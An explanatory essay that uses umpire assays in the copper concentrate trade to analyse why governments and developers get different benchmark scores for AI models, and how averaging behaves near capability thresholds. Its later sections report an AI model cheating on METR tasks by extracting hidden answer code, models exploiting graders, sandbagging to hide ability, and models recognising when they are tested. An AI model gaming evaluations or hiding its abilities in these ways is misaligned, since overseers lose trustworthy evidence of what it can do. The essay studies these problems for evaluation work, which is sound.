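| 0.10 | 5% | 4.8 | 4.7 |
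| 0.15 | 11% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.40 | 79% | 7.0 | 3.8 |

The nearest-pair rule curbs large exaggerations much better, but for small ones the choice of rule hardly matters, because most lots never reach the umpire. A narrower splitting limit helps only a little. With a limit of 0.20, a mine that added 0.15 would still gain about 5.5 tonnes under the middle-result rule, and a third of the lots would go to the umpire.

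### The fee is too small

The party whose result is further from the umpire's usually pays the umpire's fee. If the seller reports 28.40%, the buyer 28.00% and the umpire 28.15%, the seller pays, because its result is 0.25 percentage points from the umpire's and the buyer's is 0.15. If the umpire's result is exactly halfway between theirs, the parties share the fee. Law Insider's *Cost of Umpire Assay* includes this rule from agreements of Stillwater Mining, an American producer of platinum and palladium. Umicore uses it too, as do the Cerro Los Gatos and Gold Resource contracts in Law Insider's library.

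The loser pays the same fee however wrong it was. A customer of Umicore may still have to pay if it wins, because Umicore charges its customer for extra work on the reserve sample, including shipping and administration, unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing.

In 2023, Esbensen and Vogel described the fee as a heavy and nearly certain punishment for a company that tried to shift the result in its favour. In the later version, they still call the punishment nearly certain, but in a footnote they put the cost of a typical umpire analysis at $1,000 to $2,000 per element and call it "barely an incentive not to manipulate the result".

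Published prices are lower still. Intertek's *Schedule of Services & Charges 2024* (2024), from a Rotterdam laboratory that works as an umpire, lists a copper assay at $130, doubled to $260 for umpire work. Preparing the sample costs $59, and the minimum order is $350. Prices for ordinary assays do not seem to have risen much since. Actlabs' *Geochemistry Schedule of Services & Fees* (2026) lists $108.75 for measuring copper in a concentrate by titration.

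The umpire's fee does little to offset the gain from shading. On a 500-tonne lot, a mine that adds 0.15 points to its result gains about 0.34 tonnes of copper on average under the middle-result rule, worth $4,100. Its result will be further from the umpire's in 76% of disputes, so its chance of paying the $2,000 fee rises from 0.7% to 8.3% per lot. That costs the mine an extra $152 per lot on average. The fee would have to be about $54,000 to cancel the gain.

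Esbensen and Vogel's footnote is therefore right about copper concentrate, and their original view is wrong. The fee could still deter shading on small lots. On 10 tonnes of the same concentrate, shading would gain about $83 on average, less than the expected cost of a $2,000 umpire fee.

A mine may worry more about delay than about the umpire's fee. With 20 lots, adding 0.15 points raises the chance of at least one dispute from 24% to 90%, and a single dispute is enough to delay the final payment of about $3.3 million. At 5% annual interest, each month of delay costs the mine roughly $14,000. But under Lewis's timetable, the companies have to wait for the June copper price anyway, so an umpire that reports before then doesn't delay the payment.

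### Would a bigger prize for accuracy help?

Some American baseball players and their teams settle salary disputes by final-offer arbitration. Each side names a figure, and the arbitrators must choose one or the other. The idea is that splitting the difference encourages both sides to exaggerate, whereas under this procedure an exaggerated figure risks losing to a more reasonable one.

Averaging within the splitting limit gives each company a reason to shade its result, a problem that final-offer arbitration is meant to fix. The cost rule rewards the company whose result is closer to the umpire's, but only by sparing it a fee of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. If the closer result also became the settlement value, a dispute between 28.00% and 28.36% on a 500-tonne lot would put 1.8 tonnes of copper at stake, worth about $21,900.

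Final-offer arbitration does not make offers honest, though. Suppose both sides expect the same result from the umpire, with a standard deviation of σ, and care only about the average payment. A seller that raises its offer slightly gets more if it wins, but it also moves the midpoint between the offers and so becomes less likely to win. When the offers are equally far from the expected result, the seller wins half the time, and these effects balance if:

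½ = ½ × gap × 1/(σ√(2π))

gap = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

The left side is the seller's gain from each extra point it asks for, and the right side is its loss from winning less often. With σ at 0.086, the offers would be 0.22 points apart, so each party would exaggerate by about 0.11 points.

Using this procedure for disputed lots would barely reduce the mine's gain from shading. If the mine kept adding 0.15 points, the gain would fall only from 6.8 to 6.5 tonnes, because 89% of lots would still settle on the average. The procedure would also correct honest mistakes poorly. In the earlier example of two honest results three standard deviations apart, the typical error would be 1.33s, compared with 0.83s under the middle-result rule.

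The analogy fails in other ways too. Everybody understands that a salary offer is a negotiating position, but an assay is a claim about what a laboratory measured, and inventing one may be fraud. A player and a team can see each other's offers and keep bargaining until the hearing, and much of the procedure's purpose is to frighten them into a deal. A mine and a smelter disclose their results once, and if the gap is within the splitting limit, they have nothing left to negotiate.

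### Picking the best of several tests

A company can also shade its results without inventing a number. Suppose a mine's laboratory tests each sample four times. With the Canadian within-laboratory standard deviation of 0.039 points, the highest result will be about 0.04 points above the average of the four. Reporting only that result raises the settlement value by 0.02 points. On 10,000 tonnes, that is 2 tonnes of copper, worth about $24,000. The reported result is a real measurement, so a chief chemist could sign a certificate for it.

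This can happen without any plan to cheat. A chemist may repeat a test that gives a surprisingly low result but accept a surprisingly high result. If the laboratory repeats every test that comes out lower than expected and takes the mean of the two results, the results it reports will be about 0.2 standard deviations too high on average. That is less than 0.01 points for copper, but it would matter more for uneven material such as Murray's high-arsenic doré.

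Murray says Asahi used extra tests and reserve samples on that material to present its "best analytical number". He seems to mean the most reliable number, but the other company cannot tell whether a laboratory repeated tests to improve accuracy or to get a more favorable figure. The contract could prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and requiring the certificate to list every result, including repeats.

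### An honest bias looks the same

Suppose the mine reports what its laboratory finds, but the laboratory's instrument reads 0.15 points too high. About 11% of lots still go to the umpire, and the mine still pays for 76% of those disputes and gains 6.8 tonnes of copper per cargo. Asahi's high win rate at the umpire could arise this way, without any shading by the mines.

Differences of this size are common between honest laboratories. With the Canadian between-laboratory figure of 0.098 points, two laboratories picked at random would have biases at least 0.15 points apart about 28% of the time. The smelter's laboratory could also be the wrong one, reading too low.

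A laboratory's bias can begin as an honest error, but a mine that discovers its laboratory reads high has a financial reason not to correct the instrument, even while it reports exactly what the laboratory finds.

### Keeping a record over many lots

On a single lot, a difference of 0.15 points is only 1.2 standard deviations, which nobody would find suspicious. Over 20 lots, the random errors largely cancel. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of an average, falls with the square root of the number of lots:

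standard error = 0.122 / √20 ≈ 0.027 points

0.15 / 0.027 ≈ 5.5

Two unbiased laboratories would show an average difference that large less than once in ten million cargoes, so the companies could find the problem after one cargo, even if every lot had settled without an umpire.

In *Precision and Bias For Settlements*, a paper from the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum, Merks (1995) recommends this kind of monitoring. He argues that the risk in a settlement depends largely on bias and on how much the differences between exchanged assays vary, so mines and smelters should measure both. He also expects statistical quality control to reduce the need for umpires. In the example, removing the 0.15-point difference would cut disputes from about two per cargo to one for every four cargoes.

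In a simple form of statistical quality control, the companies subtract the buyer's result from the seller's for each lot and keep the sign. They might investigate when the average over 20 lots is more than three standard errors from zero, or about 0.08 points. Two unbiased laboratories would cause a false alarm about once in 370 such checks, while a steady difference of 0.15 would go undetected only about once in 160. The sign matters because without it, a seller whose results are always 0.10 points higher would have the same average gap as one whose results are 0.10 higher half the time and 0.10 lower the other half.

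A more patient seller could add only 0.05 points. That would be 1.8 standard errors after one cargo but 6.4 after twelve cargoes and 240 lots, when the seller would have gained about $360,000. But with so many lots, most pairs of honest laboratories would also show a difference too large to be chance, because their biases are rarely identical. So the companies should ask how much money the difference transfers, as well as whether it is statistically significant.

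The record shows a difference between the laboratories, but not which of them is wrong. Past umpire results can be misleading on that question, because lots tend to reach the umpire when the mine's random error is high and the smelter's is low. In the example, the smelter's unbiased laboratory would look about 0.10 points too low on disputed lots, and the mine's would look 0.25 too high instead of 0.15.

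The companies can avoid this by sending the umpire a few randomly chosen lots, including lots on which they agree. If the umpire is unbiased, a 0.15-point exaggeration would show up over ten such lots as an average difference nearly four standard errors from zero. Testing ten lots would cost $3,500 at Intertek's minimum price, or $20,000 at the top of Esbensen and Vogel's range. Murray says assay exchanges help both sides identify and correct their biases. Random checks would show them whose instrument to correct.

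Merks also reminds companies to look beyond the assay, because payment depends on three measurements:

mass of copper = wet weight × (1 − moisture) × copper grade

Suppose a cargo that weighs 10,000 tonnes when dry contains 8.0% moisture, but somebody measures 7.5%. The smelter then pays for 54 extra tonnes of concentrate. At a grade of 28%, that is 14.6 tonnes of payable copper, worth about $178,000. This is nearly twice what the mine would gain by adding 0.15 points to its assays without calling an umpire. The copper results that the companies exchange would show nothing unusual.

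### If the other company does the same

The smelter can shade its results too. If it subtracts 0.15 points from every result while the mine adds 0.15, the changes cancel out and neither company gains. But the average gap is now 0.30 points, so half of all lots go to the umpire. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by shading, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

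Companies that trade for years can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma because each can punish the other on the next cargo, but here the punishment is weak. If the smelter notices the shading after one cargo and starts shading its own results, each company pays roughly $10,000 more per cargo in umpire fees, at $2,000 per dispute. The mine gained about $80,000 on the first cargo, so it would take more than eight cargoes of retaliation to cancel that gain. At Intertek's minimum price, it would take almost fifty.

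The threat of losing a customer, or a reputation in a trade with few buyers and sellers, could do more, though how much more depends on the market. On 6 November 2026, the charge Chinese smelters earn on single cargoes fell to a record low of minus $247.20 a tonne, according to Investing News Network. Suppose a smelter has a long-term contract at minus $80, the figure Tongling had signalled for 2027. Replacing one 10,000-tonne cargo at the November price would cost it almost $1.7 million more, so it is unlikely to stop buying from a mine over $91,000 of copper.

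When concentrate is this scarce, a mine can switch smelters more easily, so smelters have more reason than mines to protect their reputations. A smelter that finds a steady difference between its assays and the mine's could ask both laboratories to test the same reference powder. It could do this without accusing the mine of anything, since an unintentional bias would produce the same difference.

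## Why a government and a developer can get different scores for the same AI model

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese AI model, solved 54.8% of the problems in a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, reported 66% for the same model and test, presumably using the figure from DeepSeek's own announcement. If a mine and a smelter disagreed by 11 points about a copper shipment, they would send a sealed sample of it to an umpire. The two testers have no equivalent sample to send, and they may not have measured the same thing.

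A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real program and a description of a fault to fix. The model works through a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that let it open files, run commands and see the results.

| Copper trade | Test of an AI model | How well they match |
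|---|---|---|
| Lot: 500 tonnes of concentrate | The model's ability across all relevant tasks | Poor. Nobody can list all the relevant tasks. |
| Sample: scoops from every part of the lot | Task set | Poor. People choose the tasks, so most relevant tasks have no chance of selection. |
| Split part: a sealed bag of the same powder | Identical snapshot with identical tasks | Good, but the two sides rarely arrange it. |
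| Laboratory | Evaluator | Fair. The evaluator often needs the developer's help to run the test. |
| Method: fire assay, titration | Harness | Poor. A better harness can increase what the model is able to do. |

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, with its settings and safeguards recorded. Two copies of it are exactly the same, which no two bags of powder are, so the division errors in the earlier equations disappear:

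developer's score = true ability + P + A₁

government's score = true ability + P + A₂

P is now the error from testing these tasks instead of all the relevant ones, and A₁ and A₂ cover everything else that affects each evaluator's score. As with copper, P cancels out of the difference between the scores but stays in their average.

A developer that has the test tasks can train its next model on them, which raises the model's score more than its ability, whereas a mine that tests its bag of powder leaves the cargo unchanged. To prevent such training, CAISI keeps some benchmarks private, including PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The developer cannot repeat a private test, so it has no result of its own to exchange.

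The evaluator may also be less independent than an assay laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Different versions and different tasks

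CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it up. CAISI ran the model on its own servers rather than through the service of its Chinese developer, Z.ai. It used a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI checked that neither the compression nor its own settings had distorted the test by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

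CAISI cannot download closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests in the same report, it used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. A developer that tested the public version, which has these safeguards on, could therefore get a lower score even if it did everything else the same way.

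Different sets of tasks that test the same kind of ability can also give very different results. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, GPT-5 scored 65.6% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. Two evaluators who each used only one of these benchmarks would disagree about whether GPT-5 was far better at hacking. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so chance may explain part of the discrepancy.

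### How far apart can chance put two scores?

Suppose a developer and a government each pick 200 tasks at random from the same large pool, and the model solves half of the pool's tasks. Each task is like a coin toss, so the standard error of a score is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The variances of the two scores add up, as they did for two assays:

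standard error of the difference = √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points

splitting limit = 1.96 × 5 ≈ 10 points

Even with the same model and the same method, the two evaluators' scores would differ by more than about 10 points one time in twenty. To reduce that 10-point limit to 5 points, each evaluator would need about 770 tasks.

CAISI's published standard errors fit this formula. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges in a benchmark called CTF-Archive Diamond. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points for that score, the same figure CAISI reports.

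If both evaluators use the same 200 tasks, neither can get an easier set than the other, and the only chance left is in the model's answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose that it always solves 80 of the tasks, never solves another 80, and solves the remaining 40 half the time. Its average score is still 50%, but only the 40 uncertain tasks can make the two scores differ:

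standard error = √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 ≈ 1.6 points

splitting limit = 1.96 × √2 × 1.6 ≈ 4.4 points

A 10-point limit would be far too wide for these evaluators.

The share of uncertain tasks can be larger than in this example. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes had two models attempt 79 hacking tasks ten times each. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 39. If half of the 200 tasks in the example each had a 50% chance of being solved, the limit would be about 7 points. The true figure would be lower, since models solve many such tasks nine times out of ten, or only once.

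Repeating the test is much more useful when both evaluators use the same tasks. If each runs every task ten times and averages the results, the 4.4-point limit falls to 1.4. With separately chosen tasks, it falls only from 9.8 to 8.9, because repetition does not remove differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. Repeat assays had the same weakness, since averaging them did not remove each laboratory's bias.

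UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has released a tool called optstop that runs a test until the result is precise enough. This saves computing costs, but it can't correct for differences between the harnesses that two testers use.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, show how much a harness can matter:

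| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. The model did much worse with maximum reasoning and the standard harness than with no reasoning and the other harness. The first setup also cost more, about $26,100 compared with $23,500.

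OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

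OpenAI gains from higher scores, but it uses these settings in its own products, so its version is arguably closer to what customers get. ARC Prize chose a plain harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions and see their weaknesses clearly. Both are reasonable aims. An umpire could not settle the disagreement with a third test, because the umpire would first have to choose a harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

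A label saying which harness produced a score helps only if people repeat it when they quote the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

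Harness changes do not always have such large effects. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the models' instructions or removing one of their tools. When they removed the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python through another tool. In CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, leaving out a Z.ai prompt that mainly specified the answer format lowered the scores by 5–10%.

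### More tokens and more attempts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually limit how many a model may use. A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches. CAISI believes its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in token budget, instructions and harness.

A higher token limit doesn't always raise a model's score. One of the models that Seah and colleagues tested ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, because the model kept repeating itself. But this model solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and the researchers warn that a more capable one might make better use of the extra tokens.

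The same researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. On the other set of hacking tasks, one model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The second model's score hardly changed. (The report's closing summary has the two models the wrong way round.)

Evaluators may also count repeated attempts differently, which can change a model's score even though its ability is the same. In the 200-task example, the average score is 50%. If an evaluator gives the model ten attempts at each task and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model will almost certainly solve all 40 uncertain tasks and score 60%.

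For a single difficult task, the way an evaluator scores repeated attempts can decide whether the answer is yes or no. UK AISI had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, and the model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. One evaluator could report a 20% success rate, and another could report that the model can complete the attack. If the true rate is 20%, a third evaluator that ran its own ten attempts would have about an 11% chance of seeing no successes.

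### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

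| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR considers none of them robust. The range in the middle row is very wide because METR had no data for several of its long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts.

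Rerunning the test would not show which rule to use. METR's usual rule makes sense for programming ability, since a model that copies the answer has not written the program. But if the question is whether a model can break into computer systems, finding a hidden answer is arguably evidence that it can. The closest comparison in the copper trade is a disagreement over whether to correct for silver lost in the slag, but the buyer and seller normally settle that in the contract before anyone tests the sample.

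METR could choose a rule only because it had noticed the cheating. CAISI searched the records of its past tests and found that models had sometimes come across existing solutions or exploited how a task was graded. An evaluator that does not look for such cases will count some of them as successes.

Scoring is even less certain when somebody has to judge the model's behaviour. In another part of their exercise, Seah and colleagues tested whether models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and had people and two other AI models judge the results. On the French tasks about sensitive information, one AI judge disagreed with the human verdict in 20% of cases and the other in 34%. Two evaluators with the same transcripts could therefore report quite different pass rates.

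### Three institutes test the same model

The best evidence on how closely government evaluators agree comes from an international network of government institutes, founded in 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta.

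The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two old benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, including questions that have no answer). The last two columns below apply the copper formula, with a splitting limit of 2.77 standard deviations.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation | Limit |
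|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 | 13.0 |

Three results are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and the true values could be anywhere from half to six times as large. Even so, the two benchmarks show different problems. On GSM8K, the institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much it let the model write. This resembled a laboratory blunder, and either of the usual umpire rules would have dealt with it. Taking the middle of the first three results gives 94.8, and averaging the nearest pair gives 95.6.

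The three institutes got different scores on SQuAD2.0 because they prompted the model differently, not because any of them made a mistake. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave only basic ones. Singapore also showed the model four worked examples. The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, but their published standard errors imply that chance would account for only about 1 point. The middle result, 77.5, is just what Singapore's instructions produced. The American figure is the better measure of the model's best performance.

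A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Seah and colleagues describe the third, for which UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests. The institutes agreed on a common starting point, and then each changed different settings. Because they were studying the settings, the results don't measure the spread between institutes, as a ring test between assay laboratories would.

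Some faults in the tasks would affect everyone who used them. The instructions for one task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which made four of ten attempts fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Two evaluators using these tasks could get similar scores and both underestimate the models.

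Members have since moved towards common methods. CAISI (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated tests after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the network has published a document on best practice.

### No clean disagreement between government and developer

There appears to be no public case in which a government and a developer tested the same snapshot of a model on the same tasks, with the same harness, budget and scoring, and got scores too far apart for chance to explain.

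CAISI scored DeepSeek V3.1 11 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek did. CAISI's version of the benchmark has 489 problems, so even if the two had chosen their problems separately, chance would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in twenty. But the gap may well be due to CAISI's different harness, instructions and budget, which is how CAISI itself explains its low scores on this benchmark.

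CAISI gave the older DeepSeek R1-0528 44.6% and Weights & Biases gave it about 45%, so CAISI's method did not lower every model's score by the same amount. V3.1 beat R1-0528 by 21 points in what appear to be DeepSeek's figures, but by only 10 points in CAISI's. V3.1 may have benefited more than R1-0528 from the harness used to produce the 66% score.

CAISI and DeepSeek also disagreed about a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's data, it was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. This disagreement seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. In CAISI's own results, DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a set of mathematics problems (97% to 92%) but lower on PortBench (44% to 60%). A mine and a smelter could disagree in the same way, without either laboratory making an error, if each took its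 own sample from an uneven cargo.

To get from these scores to eight months, CAISI estimates a single ability level for each model and a difficulty for each task:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek V4 would probably have looked better if mathematics had counted for more. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects against picking unfavourable ones. People can still disagree about which abilities matter most.

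GLM-5.2 is a similar case. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no hacking results to compare with CAISI's, although hacking is the subject most likely to concern a government.

Even CAISI's own tests may give different figures for the same model. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in a web browser's code. TechInformed quotes 24% for GLM-5.2 in an article about tests of Kimi K3. CAISI's standard error was 0.9 points, so two runs would differ by more than 2.5 points by chance one time in twenty. Chance could therefore just about explain the gap.

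UK AISI has published scores for named models, but OpenAI has not published a figure that matches UK AISI's break-in test of GPT-5.5. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published a score for any named model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the office ran hacking tests for the third exercise, but the report labels the models E and F instead of naming them.

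In the published cases where CAISI deliberately repeated a developer's test, its results agreed with the developer's. It reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on the same questions and on a mathematics competition. These tests mostly require a model to answer a question, so the harness does much less than in a test where the model has to repair a program or break into a network.

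## What averaging does when the question is whether a model crossed a threshold

When a mine and a smelter settle on the average of 28.0% and 28.3% copper, each gives up the value of 0.15 percentage points. Averaging works here because the payment rises steadily with the grade. An error of 0.1 points in the settled grade changes the payment for a 10,000-tonne cargo by the value of 10 tonnes of copper, whether the true grade is 24% or 29%.

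A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a developer's policy requires action. The developer has no extra duty until the model reaches that level, and then the whole duty applies. A ten-point error does no harm if the model is far below the threshold either way, but close to the threshold a one-point error can change whether the duty applies.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) says that companies have set most of the existing thresholds themselves. It describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against misuse and theft, and how Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks.

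The American government created its own threshold in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order creates no legally enforceable rights. The scheme also has no equivalent of an assay exchange, because the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

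### An invented case

Suppose a law requires a developer to delay a model's release and strengthen its safeguards if the model can solve at least 50% of a large pool of hacking tasks. The developer and the government each test the model on 200 tasks from the pool. The developer reports 84 solved, or 42%, and the government 112, or 56%. (The law and all the numbers are invented.)

With a splitting limit of 15 points, the two sides average their scores:

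settlement value = (42 + 56) / 2 = 49%

The model is below the threshold, so the developer has no duty. With a splitting limit of 10 points, the two sides need an umpire. Suppose the umpire finds that the model solved 98 of the 200 tasks, or 49%. That is the middle result, so the developer again has no duty. The nearest-pair rule also gives 49%, because the three results are equally spaced. If the umpire had found two more tasks solved, the middle result would have been 50% and the full duty would have applied.

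If the law instead charged the developer $100,000 for each percentage point, the fee would be $4.2 million by the developer's score and $5.6 million by the government's. The average would be $4.9 million, and each side would give up $700,000. With a threshold, the same average settles the whole dispute in the developer's favour. Had the developer reported 45%, the average would have been 50.5%, and the government would have won. So when the two scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, averaging favours the side whose score is further from it.

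This also changes what a party gains by shading its result. In the copper trade, each 0.1 points a seller adds to its assay earns it a little more. Suppose the developer in this case really found 46% and expects the government to report 56%. Reporting 44% gains it nothing, because the average is still 50%, but any figure from 41% to just under 44% frees it from the duty without bringing in the umpire.

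The size of the gap between two scores is a poor reason to call an umpire here. If the threshold is 50%, scores of 20% and 34% don't need a third test even though they are 14 points apart, because both are well below it. Scores of 49% and 51% lead to opposite conclusions with a gap of only 2 points.

In copper contracts, the arsenic penalty starts from zero at the agreed limit and rises with the excess, so crossing the limit doesn't cause a sudden jump. Lawmakers could scale some duties the same way, for instance by giving the government a longer period of early access to more capable models. Scaling would not help where the only decision is whether to release a model.

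### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If both evaluators drew their tasks at random and tested equally well, their scores would differ by 14 points by chance only about once in 200 cases. Different harnesses are a more likely explanation. The model may solve 42% of the tasks with the developer's tools and 56% with the government's, in which case both measurements are accurate and the 49% average is not the model's solve rate with either set of tools.

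When a test measures a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because an attacker can look for the best tools available. Poor instructions or too few tokens can lower a model's score, but they cannot raise it above what the model is able to do. On this view, a valid score of 56% shows that the model crossed the threshold, and the 42% is no evidence against it.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes this argument about developers' own tests, whose results it calls "a lower bound, not an upper bound". It recommends that developers publish them as such and disclose how they tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a claim about ability in an academic paper describes only a testing setup unless it includes the elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability. It cites a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that models that fail without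 tools often succeed when testers give them better ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are a recent example.

A model could also hide what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that such a model could be released with too few safeguards. They found that better elicitation restored the full scores of models that were hiding ability, but sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not.

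Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate the two kinds of prompt better than chance. It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. That could affect a hazard score, because refusals count as failures.

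Other results point the other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effects vary in size and even direction between models, and that adding or removing remarks about being tested has at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of recognising a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces under every condition, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

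*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as people intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. Most research on this problem is about behaviour rather than ability. It justifies checking a low hazard score more closely, but not assuming that every low score is wrong.

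### A high score can be wrong too

The argument for trusting the higher score holds only if that score is valid. If the tasks leaked into its training data, the model may have memorized answers it could not work out. A lenient grader may accept half-finished attacks. Some models also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Better elicitation may lead to more cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tended weakly to exploit flaws in their tasks more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. An evaluator who allows more reasoning to bring out a model's full ability could therefore get a higher score that comes from cheating.

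Always taking the highest score also favors tests that came out high by chance. The next table assumes several equally good tests of the same model, each with its own 200 randomly chosen tasks and the usual standard error of about 3.5 points. The last column is for a model that can actually solve 45% of the pool and so should not trigger the duty.

| Number of tests | How far the highest score exceeds the truth, on average | Chance that at least one score reaches 50% |
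|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 9% |
| 3 | 3.0 points | 24% |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 37% |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 60% |

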